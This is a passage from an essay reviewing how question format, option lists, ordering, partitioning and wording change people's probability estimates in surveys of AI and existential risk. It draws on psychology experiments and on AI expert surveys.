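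The forecasts changed very little during the tournament compared with the graduates' swing. Between the private forecasts at the start and the final ones, the experts' median for AI-caused extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. But the participants used the same format throughout, so this steadiness doesn't show how they would have answered in another format.

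Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, don't treat this steadiness as a sign of knowledge either. They think one would expect it from people who look for evidence that confirms their views and who have little fear of embarrassment because nobody will soon prove them wrong. They acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

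### Clinicians who assess danger for a living

In 2000, Slovic and colleagues tested whether familiarity with a subject protects people from format effects by asking forensic clinicians, who know the subject well, to judge patients' risk of violence. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and received 409 completed ones, a response rate of 28%. The clinicians read summaries of patients hospitalised with mental disorders, judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated each as a high, medium or low risk.

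The clinicians still gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small values, and neither instruction nor asking for frequencies removed the effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that having thought about a topic protects experts from this effect. Violence by a patient is a much more ordinary event than human extinction, and clinicians have at least some chance of hearing what happened after a discharge, whereas AI researchers have never seen a case of what they are judging.

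Formats can influence clinicians' decisions as well as their estimates. *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002) reports that clinicians in the earlier work were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if the risk was given as "20 out of 100 patients" than as "20% likely". The follow-up study found this effect only among clinicians in forensic facilities. Slovic and colleagues had suggested that frequencies call up more frightening images, because twenty violent people are easy to picture. Clinicians in forensic facilities may have more such images to draw on, in which case their experience made them more sensitive to the format.

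*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes similar difficulties in a Dutch project in which researchers asked cancer specialists for a large number of probabilities about patients with cancer of the oesophagus. The specialists had to mark several probabilities at once on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable because the line gave them so little guidance, and they seemed to place their marks partly so that the spacing looked attractive. The researchers then asked them to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which proved very difficult, if not impossible, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. Comparisons with lotteries also went badly because the specialists found many of the lotteries hard to imagine.

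This was an account of problems in one project, without a control group. But it helps explain how people who know a subject well can still take cues from a response scale. The specialists knew how the disease behaves, but they didn't hold that knowledge as a set of probabilities. Much the same may be true of AI researchers. They know how models learn and where they fail, but pollsters ask them for a number that their work never requires.

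We can't tell from these studies how far AI experts' answers would fall. If they fell by the same factor as the average in Slovic and Monahan's experiment, the experts' 3% for AI would become about 0.8%. That drop would matter for policy, but 0.8% is still roughly 250,000 times the graduates' 1 in 30 million. However, the clinicians were judging an event that is not extremely rare, so their answers had less room to fall.

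The clinicians are also a better guide to AI experts than to superforecasters, because clinicians and AI experts know a subject, while superforecasters have practice in stating probabilities and finding out how wrong they were. Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters' small distinctions between probabilities contain real information, which is a reason to expect more consistency from them. However, superforecasters built that record on questions with probabilities much larger than 1 in 10 million, and nobody can build a similar record on extinction.

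### Asking the experts again

The obvious test is to give AI experts and superforecasters both formats. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't yet repeated the graduates' survey with either group, though it might. Morris had already described plans to pay top forecasters to judge events with tiny probabilities and to check whether their answers contradicted one another. The institute has also been testing which formats produce more accurate answers about small risks.

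The dispute resumed in November 2025, after the institute published results from its standing panel of AI experts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Yarrow, 2025) mainly criticised a question about the speed of AI progress, but it also cited the 750,000-fold difference as proof that how a question is presented can severely bias answers. One of the panel report's authors replied that this mixed up two problems, because the graduates' survey revealed a difficulty in measuring very low probabilities, whereas framing is mostly about how a question is phrased.

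A format that gives people more room below 1% does little for someone who thinks the probability is 40%. The magnifier scale left estimates of likely events unchanged in its developers' own test, though not in a later one. The graduates' results are therefore a poor guide to how far off the panel's answers about AI progress by 2030 might be, but they are much more relevant to its answers about extinction and mass death. Yarrow was still right that nobody can tell how much a question's framing matters from a single version of it. A panel member who had earlier urged Yarrow to take the survey seriously conceded part of the argument after being reminded of the extinction results, and said that researchers should probably test several framings more often. They still saw no better way than a survey to learn what experts think.

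The report's author also wrote that the institute was testing framing and ways of collecting answers in the panel itself, and would share more later. A useful test would randomly assign panellists to answer in percentages or as 1-in-X, with and without reference events, to fill every cell of the table above. It should also include some catastrophes for which the panellists have never published or memorised a number. An expert who has been telling people "10%" for years will probably write "1 in 10", so a test that asked only about AI-caused extinction could make experts seem less affected by the format than they are.

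## Do the listed options and their order move answers?

In 2021, Bensinger criticised the answer options in another survey of people who work on AI risk. That survey asked respondents which of 33 probabilities was closest to their estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI, whereas his own had an empty box for the answer. He copied out the list in the discussion of *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*.

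| Part of the list | Options | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5% | 5 |
| 1% to 10% | Every whole percentage | 10 |
| Above 10% | 15% to 100% in steps of five | 18 |

Of the 33 options, 14 are below 10% and only two are above 90%. The middle option is 20%, whereas the midpoint of a linear slider is 50%.

The survey's main aim was to find out which AI catastrophe scenarios researchers considered most likely. Its organisers invited 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Bensinger argued that by offering many fine distinctions between low probabilities and few between high ones, the organisers were signalling that low answers were normal.

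The results fit his argument but don't test it. The median answer was 10%, compared with 30% for the closest question in Bensinger's survey, even though the organisers' definition was broader and also counted misuse of AI. One of the organisers suggested other reasons for the gap. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where people tend to be very worried about AI, compared with 2% in the other survey. Some people may also have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", and Bensinger's phrase about the future being "drastically less" valuable may sound more likely.

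The institute's staff account for at most part of the gap, because Bensinger's median was still 26% when he excluded them and everyone who gave no affiliation. But he had invited people at OpenAI and DeepMind, whom the other survey left out, and that survey covered more small organisations. Given these differences between the samples, the effect of the list could be large or close to zero.

Respondents don't seem to have just ticked the middle of the list. Random choices would have produced a median of about 20% and a mean of about 33%, but the actual median was 10% and the mean 23%. A list can still lower people's answers without bringing them to its midpoint.

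A designer could remove the asymmetry by mirroring the options below 50%, so that the list included 91% and 99.9999% as well as 9% and 0.0001%. This would make 45 options, with 50% in the middle. But if Bensinger is right, the new list could raise the answers of people who had only a vague belief that catastrophe was unlikely, so it isn't obvious which list would be neutral.

### What people infer from the range

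The best-known evidence for Bensinger's argument comes from Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985, *Response scales*), who asked 132 adults how long they watched television each day. Some chose from a list of short times and others from a list of long ones. *Response alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) gives the full results.

| Short times | Share of answers | Long times | Share of answers |
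|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0% |

Both lists let people say whether they watched television for more than two and a half hours. On the first list, 16.2% said they did, compared with 37.5% on the second. Schwarz and Hippler argue that people assume the researcher knows what is typical and has put it in the middle of the list, so someone who thinks they watch about as much as everyone else picks an option near the middle, whatever amount it gives.

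Lists can also change how people interpret an answer. People who had used the list of short times said television played a larger part in their leisure, presumably because their answers were closer to the top. In another study that Schwarz and Hippler describe, experienced doctors were more likely to consider a symptom serious if the patient had reported "twice a week" on a list of low frequencies. Readers of a catastrophe poll might similarly find an answer of 20% more alarming if it was near the top of the list than in the middle.

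Another possible explanation for the television result is that people know how much they watch but feel embarrassed to tick an option that looks extreme. Schwarz and Bienias (1987), in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, tried to separate embarrassment from guesswork by asking 142 students about their own viewing, a close friend's or a typical student's. Embarrassment should mainly affect students' answers about themselves, while guesswork should most affect their answers about a typical student.

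When students described themselves, 12% reported more than 10 hours a week on the low list and 44% did on the high list. When they described a typical student, the shares were 13% and 71%. The same researchers then asked 80 male students about drinking beer. The list made a difference of 15 percentage points when the men described themselves and 45 points when they described a friend. The larger effect on reports about others favours guesswork, but only weakly, because it was not significantly different from the effect on self-reports in either experiment.

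The list could affect answers about extinction a lot if people rely on it because they lack better information. Schwarz and Hippler report that the television effect disappeared when people could refresh their memories, for example by looking through a programme guide. Nobody can look up the chance of extinction in the same way. But an AI researcher who already has a considered estimate, or has at least memorised a number, may not need hints from the list.

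Embarrassment could also matter more for AI than for television. One person who took the 33-option survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65% where they expected respected colleagues to answer 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, and their unease came from that expectation, not from the list. But a list with few high options could make such a person feel even more unusual.

Slovic and Monahan's experiment is closer to a catastrophe poll because participants chose probabilities. They chose much lower ones when the scale listed more small probabilities. The shift would probably be smaller among researchers who had already thought about AI risk, but the result makes Bensinger's complaint about the balance of the list quite plausible.

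The range of options may even change which event people have in mind. In another experiment that Schwarz and Hippler describe, people reported how often they felt "really annoyed". Those who chose from low frequencies later gave more extreme examples of what annoyed them, apparently because they took the question to be about serious annoyances. Someone who sees 0.0001% at the top of a list might likewise take "existential catastrophe" to mean the death of every human, even if the definition also covers lesser disasters.

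### Whether the lowest option should come first

Bensinger also noticed that the list started with its lowest number. He had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach options as high as 65%. He thought people might anchor on 0.0001% and adjust upwards, though he leaned towards thinking the order hadn't mattered much.

Order can greatly affect answers when the options have no natural sequence. In the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers showed Americans a card with 13 qualities and asked for the three most desirable in a child. The card listed the qualities in the standard order for 905 respondents and in reverse for 446.

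| Quality | Position in each order | Chosen in standard order | Chosen in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st, then 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd, then 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th, then 3rd | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th, then 1st | 6.5% | 16.4% |

People chose all four qualities more often when they appeared near the top of the card. Assignment to the orders wasn't perfectly random, since people who saw the standard order were better educated, but the researchers thought this probably made the effect look smaller. When the same people chose the three least important qualities, order made almost no difference.

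Schwarz and Hippler suggest that people reading options on a card think most carefully about the first ones, because they are still thinking about those when they reach the later ones. If an interviewer reads the options aloud, people think most about the last ones, so they tend to favor options at the end of the list instead.

These results don't transfer easily to a list of probabilities. Probabilities are listed in order, so a person who believes the chance is 40% knows to scroll down to it, but someone reading "good manners" can't guess that "honesty" comes later. Schwarz and Hippler report that order effects are rare on ordered scales, such as one from "excellent" to "poor", which supports Bensinger's doubt.

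However, a scale from "excellent" to "poor" has only a few options, and some later research found that reversing longer scales had larger effects. Order might also matter for people with vague beliefs. Suppose someone would accept any answer from 5% to 30% and ticks the first acceptable option. They would choose 5% if the list started with the lowest option and 30% if it started with the highest, and a few people like this could noticeably change the mean.

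In their exchange about the list, neither Bensinger nor the organiser who replied cited an experiment that reversed the order of the options in a catastrophe poll, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. An online survey could easily test this by showing half the respondents the lowest option first and the other half the highest first.

The order in which a poll names different dangers may deserve more attention than the order in which it lists probabilities. Schwarz and Hippler describe studies in which people considered foods such as potatoes more typically German after seeing rice on the list, and other drinks more typically German after vodka than after beer. Similarly, someone who has just judged the chance that an asteroid will destroy civilisation may find AI more threatening by comparison.

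In O'Hagan's census questions, anchoring had the opposite effect, pulling later answers towards the earlier figure. Pollsters who can't predict which way the order will shift answers should randomise the order of the dangers and check whether it makes a difference.

### The pull towards equal shares

How a question divides up the possible outcomes also affects people's answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities were biased towards an equal share for each event listed, an effect called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by treating all the events as equally likely, then adjust too little for what they know. The television effect, by contrast, depends on which numbers people can choose as answers.

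A question can suggest how to divide the possibilities without listing any options. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, yes and no, with an equal share of 50% each. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven outcomes, with about 14% each. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several experiments of this kind with 603 Americans, randomly assigning each person to one type of wording.

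| Subject | Equal share, yes/no wording | Median answer | Equal share, other wording | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 50% | 23.75% | 14% | 15% |
| Sports | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Share prices | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Weather, five days of seven | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction. The fourth question is especially useful because the yes/no wording had the lower equal share there and also got the lower answers. But the difference for share prices was not statistically significant, and the one for sports was significant in only one of two tests. The effects were generally weaker than in Fox and Rottenstreich's original 2003 study. Ding and Feldman also found no effect when they asked people to accept or decline a bet instead of asking them for a probability.

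Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found a larger effect when people judged themselves. He put participants in random groups of four and paid them in a way designed to reward honest answers. When he asked for the probabilities of ranking first and not ranking first, the average answer for first place was 38%. When he asked for the probability of each of the four ranks, the average for first place was 22%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the correct average of 25%. A researcher who asked only the first question would have concluded that people were very overconfident.

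Zihlmann describes the reported probability *r* as a mixture of a person's belief *b* and the equal share *d*:

*r* = (1 − *α*)*b* + *αd*.

Here *α* is the weight people give to the equal share, *d*. In the ranking experiment, *d* was 50% for one group and 25% for the other. The groups' answers differed by 16 percentage points and their equal shares by 25, so *α* is 16/25, or 0.64. Substituting this into either group's result gives a belief of about 17%. On this calculation, people were actually underconfident, as Zihlmann also concludes.

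The calculation assumes that people give the same weight to the equal share in both versions of the question, which they may not. There is some evidence that the correction helps, though. Zihlmann applied it to data from four settings, including sports betting and German households' inflation expectations, and the corrected figures predicted what happened better than the raw answers did.

For rare events, the formula implies that even a small weight on the equal share can push answers far above what people believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of extinction is 1 in a million but gives the equal share a weight of 0.1. A yes/no question has an equal share of 50%, so they would answer 5%, the same as the graduates' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. They would also answer 5% if they believed the chance was 1 in a billion, because nearly all of the answer would come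 from the 50%.

Probably not everyone answers like this. Under the formula, nobody can give an answer lower than *αd*, so a person who answers a yes/no question with 0.01% can give the equal share a weight of at most 0.0002. The superforecasters' median for extinction by engineered pathogens was 0.01%, so they must either have almost ignored the equal share or have started from something other than 50%.

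People sometimes favour the middle options even when equal shares are correct. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, told 379 people that an opponent in an auction would bid at random, with every bid in a given range equally likely. After passing a test of whether they understood this, participants divided 100% among five equal parts of the range, so the correct answer was 20% for each. More than 72% gave some other answer, and most put the highest probability somewhere inside the range rather than at either end. In the main version of the experiment, the average was about 30% for the middle part and 12% for each end.

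This suggests that both the number of outcomes listed in a catastrophe poll and their positions could affect answers. If the outcomes run from best to worst, extinction is at one end, and people with no real opinion might give it less than an equal share of the probability.

### Listing the causes separately

People can judge extinction more likely when a pollster names the ways it could happen. Psychologists call this unpacking. The idea is that people give a higher total probability to an event's separate causes than to the event as a whole, even if the causes don't overlap and together cover every case. Zihlmann cites Tversky and Koehler's 1994 work among the research on how descriptions of possible outcomes affect probability judgments.

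For example, a respondent might put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 2%. A second poll could have separate questions about extinction through an AI that seizes control, an AI-assisted pandemic, an AI-triggered war and any other route, with instructions to count each case only once. If the respondent gives 1% to each, the total is 4%. They may have remembered dangers they overlooked the first time, or they may have used 1% as the smallest number that felt reasonable.

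The higher total would be a better estimate if the respondent had forgotten about pandemics until the pollster named them. But if the total kept rising as the pollster divided the same causes more finely, the respondent would mostly be reacting to the number of questions.

### Two surveys that divide up AI's future

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". This format could pull answers towards equal shares, because someone with no idea might give each outcome 20%. The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, so most researchers didn't give it an equal share.

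The equal share could still have raised the researchers' answers. If they gave it a weight of 0.2, their average belief would be about 6%, not 9%. But they might have neglected the worst outcome because it was at one end of the scale, as many of Crosetto's participants neglected the ends of theirs. Their average belief could then have been higher than 9%.

The same survey also asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That question has two outcomes, so its equal share is 50%, and partition dependence predicts higher answers. The mean was higher, at 16.2% for the main version. Zihlmann's formula could explain the difference if researchers gave the equal share a weight of 0.24 and had an average belief of about 5.5%.

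But the median was 5% on both questions. If everyone had given the equal share a weight of 0.24, the median should have risen by about 7 percentage points, as the mean did. The results fit better with a smaller group giving very high answers to the direct question, some of whom may have typed 50 to mean "no idea". The questions also described somewhat different events, and the researchers answered both kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of outcomes.

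The survey with the 33-option list also asked people to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then to divide 100% among five named scenarios and "other scenarios". An equal split would give each of the six categories 16.7%. The five named scenarios each had a mean between 15% and 18% and a median between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had a mean of 25% and a median of 20%.

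Individual answers were much less even than the averages. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every named scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Averages this close can result from opposing views cancelling out, as well as from people who have no idea and divide their points almost equally.

The spread of the answers gives a rough idea of which is closer to the truth. If everyone had given equal shares, the average distance from the mean would have been zero. If the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario, it would have been about 28 percentage points. It was actually between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. So people did have definite views, though they may have shifted them towards equal shares. They also reported little confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

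The high figure for "other" is a little surprising, because Schwarz and Hippler report that survey respondents rarely use such an option, even when their opinion isn't on the list. The respondents in this survey had thought about AI risk for themselves, and some wrote down scenarios that nobody had published, so they may have relied less on the list than most people would.

Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. Dividing the probability equally among all six categories would give the same total, but 50% could also be what respondents believed. A pollster could test this by randomly giving half of a new sample a version that merges the three scenarios into one. That version would have four categories, so an equal split would give misaligned AI 25% instead of 50%. A large fall in the answers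 would suggest that much of the original 50% came from splitting one kind of catastrophe into three, while little change would suggest that it reflected a real belief.

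## How the wording of the event, date and condition changes answers

Changing the event, deadline or condition changes the question, so the answer may rightly change. But people also give different answers to wordings that mean the same or nearly the same thing. Some of the best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose organisers have randomly assigned respondents to different wordings since 2016.

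AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on the first wave, which surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. The 2022 wave had 738 respondents, and the 2023 wave had nearly four times as many. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that a fourth wave had been run in 2024 and its results were coming soon. The 2023 answers are three years old, so they are a better guide to how researchers react to wording than to what they believe now.

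At each stage of the survey, respondents are randomly assigned a question or a version of a question, so a clear difference in answers between two versions probably comes from the questions themselves. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, though critics have sometimes mistaken the small number of answers for a sign that people skipped questions.

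### Asking for a date or for a probability

Half of the respondents estimated how likely AI is to reach a milestone within 10, 20 or 50 years ("fixed-years" questions). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% ("fixed-probabilities" questions). Both kinds of question are about the same belief, so a person who sees a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "50%" to the 20-year question and "20 years" to the 50% question.

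Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the average curve for this milestone reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who answered with dates, and after 34 years (2057) among people who answered with probabilities. The published forecast, 2047, came from weighting both groups equally.

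The fixed-years questions also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. After the first wave, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which kind of question gives more accurate forecasts, and they still didn't know after the third. Averaging the two groups' forecasts is a reasonable compromise, but the resulting date, 2047, is not one that either group gave.

The pull towards equal shares can't easily explain the gap. For a yes/no question about a given year, an equal share is 50%, so the pull would raise lower probabilities and reduce higher ones but leave 50% unchanged. The average would therefore still cross 50% in the same year, apart from any distortion from the curve-fitting. Anchoring seems more plausible, because the fixed-years questions show people distant dates, while the others leave them to think of a date themselves. For high-level machine intelligence, the most distant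 date was 40 years instead of 50 because Grace and colleagues repeated a mistake from an earlier wave to keep the results comparable. A pollster could test for anchoring by asking one group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 5, 10 and 20.

Some people misunderstood the questions. In 2023, 196 participants gave lower probabilities for longer periods, which cannot be correct because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, as if they had divided the probability between separate periods.

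Another problem with questions that fix the probability is that some people think the event may never happen. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of question in May 2024 to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience will exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
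|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, people's median forecasts did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. So the large gap in the Expert Survey may not appear for every event or every method of analysis. But answers about the far future were still inconsistent. When asked for a probability, members of the public gave a 60% chance by 2100, but when asked for the year when the chance would reach 90%, they chose 2075.

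People who had to name a year could not choose "never", which probably explains much of this. When asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't honestly name a year when the chance reaches 90%, because for them it never rises above 75%.

The same problem would be much worse for extinction. Most respondents put the chance well below 50%, so asking them when it will reach 50% would mostly produce invented dates. A pollster could ask when it will reach 1%, but would still need to offer "never" as an answer.

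### All tasks and all occupations

Some respondents to the Expert Survey estimated when machines will outperform people at every task. Others estimated when machines will do so in every occupation, which the organisers called "full automation of labor". The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached each probability.

| Forecast | 2016 wave | 2022 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
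| All tasks, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. These gaps are surprising because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

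Grace and colleagues don't know why. The two questions differed in more than one word. Only people who were asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who were asked about occupations first had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last that machines could do. Some of them may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although both groups were told to consider only what was feasible.

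Thinking about particular jobs could well have led people to give later dates for full automation. Full automation requires machines to master every job, so each difficult example gives people another reason to expect a delay. Listing several routes to extinction, by contrast, tends to raise the total probability people give, because any one of them would be enough.

The organisers also tried a third approach, asking researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own field had happened since they started working in it, and extrapolating from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that the 2023 respondents gave for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This suggests that the occupations figure is the outlier, although the extrapolation ignored any acceleration and covered only one field at a time.

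Even the trend depends on the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, both 50% dates moved earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks barely moved, while the date for occupations moved later by 26 years. Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so that shift may be partly noise.

These dates matter for questions about catastrophe, because anyone who estimates the risk from advanced AI within 100 years has to guess when such AI will arrive. Arrival in 2047 would leave most of that period for a catastrophe to happen, while arrival in 2116 would leave only a few years.

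### Events that can happen at any time

Some events, such as elections, have a scheduled date. Others, such as wars and pandemics, can happen on any day before a deadline. Questions about extinction by 2100 are of this open-ended kind. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) compared 775 Metaculus questions about scheduled events with 798 about open-ended ones and found that forecasters overestimate open-ended events more. When forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the open-ended ones 17.1%.

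The questions about scheduled and open-ended events covered different topics and attracted different people. Hoga and Lehmann therefore balanced the topics and compared how each of 202 forecasters answered the two kinds of question. For events that happen 30% of the time, they estimated an average forecast of 32.9% if the event was scheduled and 36.4% if it was open-ended.

Their explanation is impatience. Metaculus awards points when the outcome is known, so someone who predicts a war gets credit soon if it breaks out next month, but someone who predicts peace has to wait until the deadline. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens at all, *q* the probability that it happens early, and *r* the extra value that a forecaster places on an early reward. If the forecaster wants the best expected Brier score, weighted in this way, the best forecast is

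*G* = (*p* + *qr*) / (1 + *qr*).

Suppose *p* is 30%, *q* is 20% and the forecaster values early rewards 25% more than late ones. Then *G* is 0.35/1.05, or 33.3%. Honest reporting is optimal only if *q* or *r* is zero. Metaculus's logarithmic scoring rule leads to the same formula.

The data don't prove that impatience is the cause. In a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, the forecasts were too low, as the theory predicts. Hoga and Lehmann think this result makes a cognitive bias an implausible explanation. It counts against a simple habit of giving high numbers, but people who overestimate the chance of dramatic change would produce the same pattern.

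The effect also looks small for unlikely events. For events that happen 10% of the time, Hoga and Lehmann's fitted model implies average forecasts of about 14% for scheduled events and 15% for open-ended ones. Most of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and Hoga and Lehmann expect more distortion over longer periods. However, most catastrophe polls don't score their respondents. The Expert Survey, for example, offered participants $50 whatever they answered.

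Scoring would push forecasts of extinction the other way. Forecasters can collect a reward only if humanity survives, so a selfish forecaster should always answer 0%. For lesser disasters, Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a certain date and to give no reward until that date.

### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2022, the Expert Survey had two versions of its direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The cause was "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control version. The 2023 survey added a third version with a 100-year deadline. About half of the 2023 respondents got the general version and a quarter got each of the others.

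| Version | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 47% |
| Loss of control | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | – | 5% (14.4%) | 41% |

Human extinction from a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general. Anyone who gave 5% to the general version and 10% to the loss-of-control version would have contradicted themselves. But nobody answered both versions, so the results don't show that any individual did so.

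Rounding explains why the median doubled. Many people answer 5% or 10%, and few choose a number in between. If 53 out of 100 people answer 5% or less and 47 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If four people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, although the other 96 haven't changed their answers. The actual shares answering 10% or more in 2023 were 47% and 51%, and a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

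The means suggest that the wording had some effect as well. In 2023 they were 16.2% and 19.4%, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time with samples this large. The 2022 gap was in the same direction, but only 149 and 162 people answered, too few to tell whether the wording had an effect.

Naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine, as when pollsters list the causes of extinction separately. Or some people may have taken "human inability to control" as a given and estimated the chance of extinction if humans can't control AI, which could reasonably be higher.

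The 100-year deadline lowered the mean answer by only 1.8 percentage points. Taken literally, this means researchers place almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. That would make sense if they expect powerful AI by 2047, but not if they expect it around 2116. They may also have been thinking of the next few decades whichever version of the question they saw.

AI Impacts concludes that the finding is robust because all these versions, and the survey's question about five long-run outcomes, had medians of 5% or 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers worried about how the survey framed its questions and about AI Impacts' funding from groups that promote effective altruism.

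The survey probably didn't attract only worried people, because the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Framing may still have affected the answers, since all four questions mention human extinction. The similar answers to these questions show that small changes in wording don't matter much, but not how researchers would have answered a very different question, such as how likely humanity is to survive and stay in control.

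### What people count as extinction or doom

Swapping one phrase for a near-synonym may make little difference. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a July 2018 survey of 395 US adults, some of whom estimated the chance that humans will "go extinct" and others the chance that they will "be wiped out". The answers didn't differ significantly, even though the second phrase sounds more violent. But with about 200 people per group and such widely spread answers, the survey would probably have missed a difference of three or four percentage points in the average estimate for the next 100 years, which was 16%.

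The same people paid more attention to the deadline. They answered for 50, 100 and 500 years in random order, and their medians were 1%, 5% and 20%. A constant risk of 5% per century would give 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500, so only the 50-year estimate looks low. A third of the respondents had typed 0 for that period. Seeing several deadlines may have prompted people to adjust their answers. The AI researchers each saw only one version, and the deadline barely affected their answers. A reader suggested checking this explanation by looking only at each person's first answer.

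The 2018 study also mentions earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg, who put an identically worded question to two samples of more than 200 people from the same website. The medians were 1% and 0.00001%. Because the median can differ by a factor of 100,000 even when the wording is the same, a single comparison between two polls can't show much about the effect of wording.

"Doom" is much vaguer than "extinction". In a poll on an online forum, 21 people chose the mildest outcome they would count as doom from a list that included human extinction, AI taking control without bloodshed, and humanity getting richer but more unequal. About 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people then estimated the chance that AI as capable as humans would cause mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. Even fewer estimated the chance of disempowerment without mass deaths, and their median was also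 15%.

These samples are tiny, but the organiser's own answers show how much can depend on the definition. The organiser put mass loss of life at 15% and disempowerment without it at 60%, so their probability of doom is either 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment alone counts.

The Expert Survey avoids some of this confusion by mentioning disempowerment, but respondents must still judge what counts. Suppose AI takes permanent control, prevents humans from settling space and makes everyone on Earth healthier and richer. One researcher might consider this disempowerment "similarly severe" to extinction, while another would be glad to live in that world. A February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit on existential security asked more simply about "permanent human disempowerment" by 2100, and the median answer was 25%. But the summit brought together leading figures in AI safety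 and existential risk, so the higher figure is weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

An answer can also be mistaken for a probability when the question asked for something else. In its panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a probability. After critics objected in November 2025, the institute changed the text to match the question.

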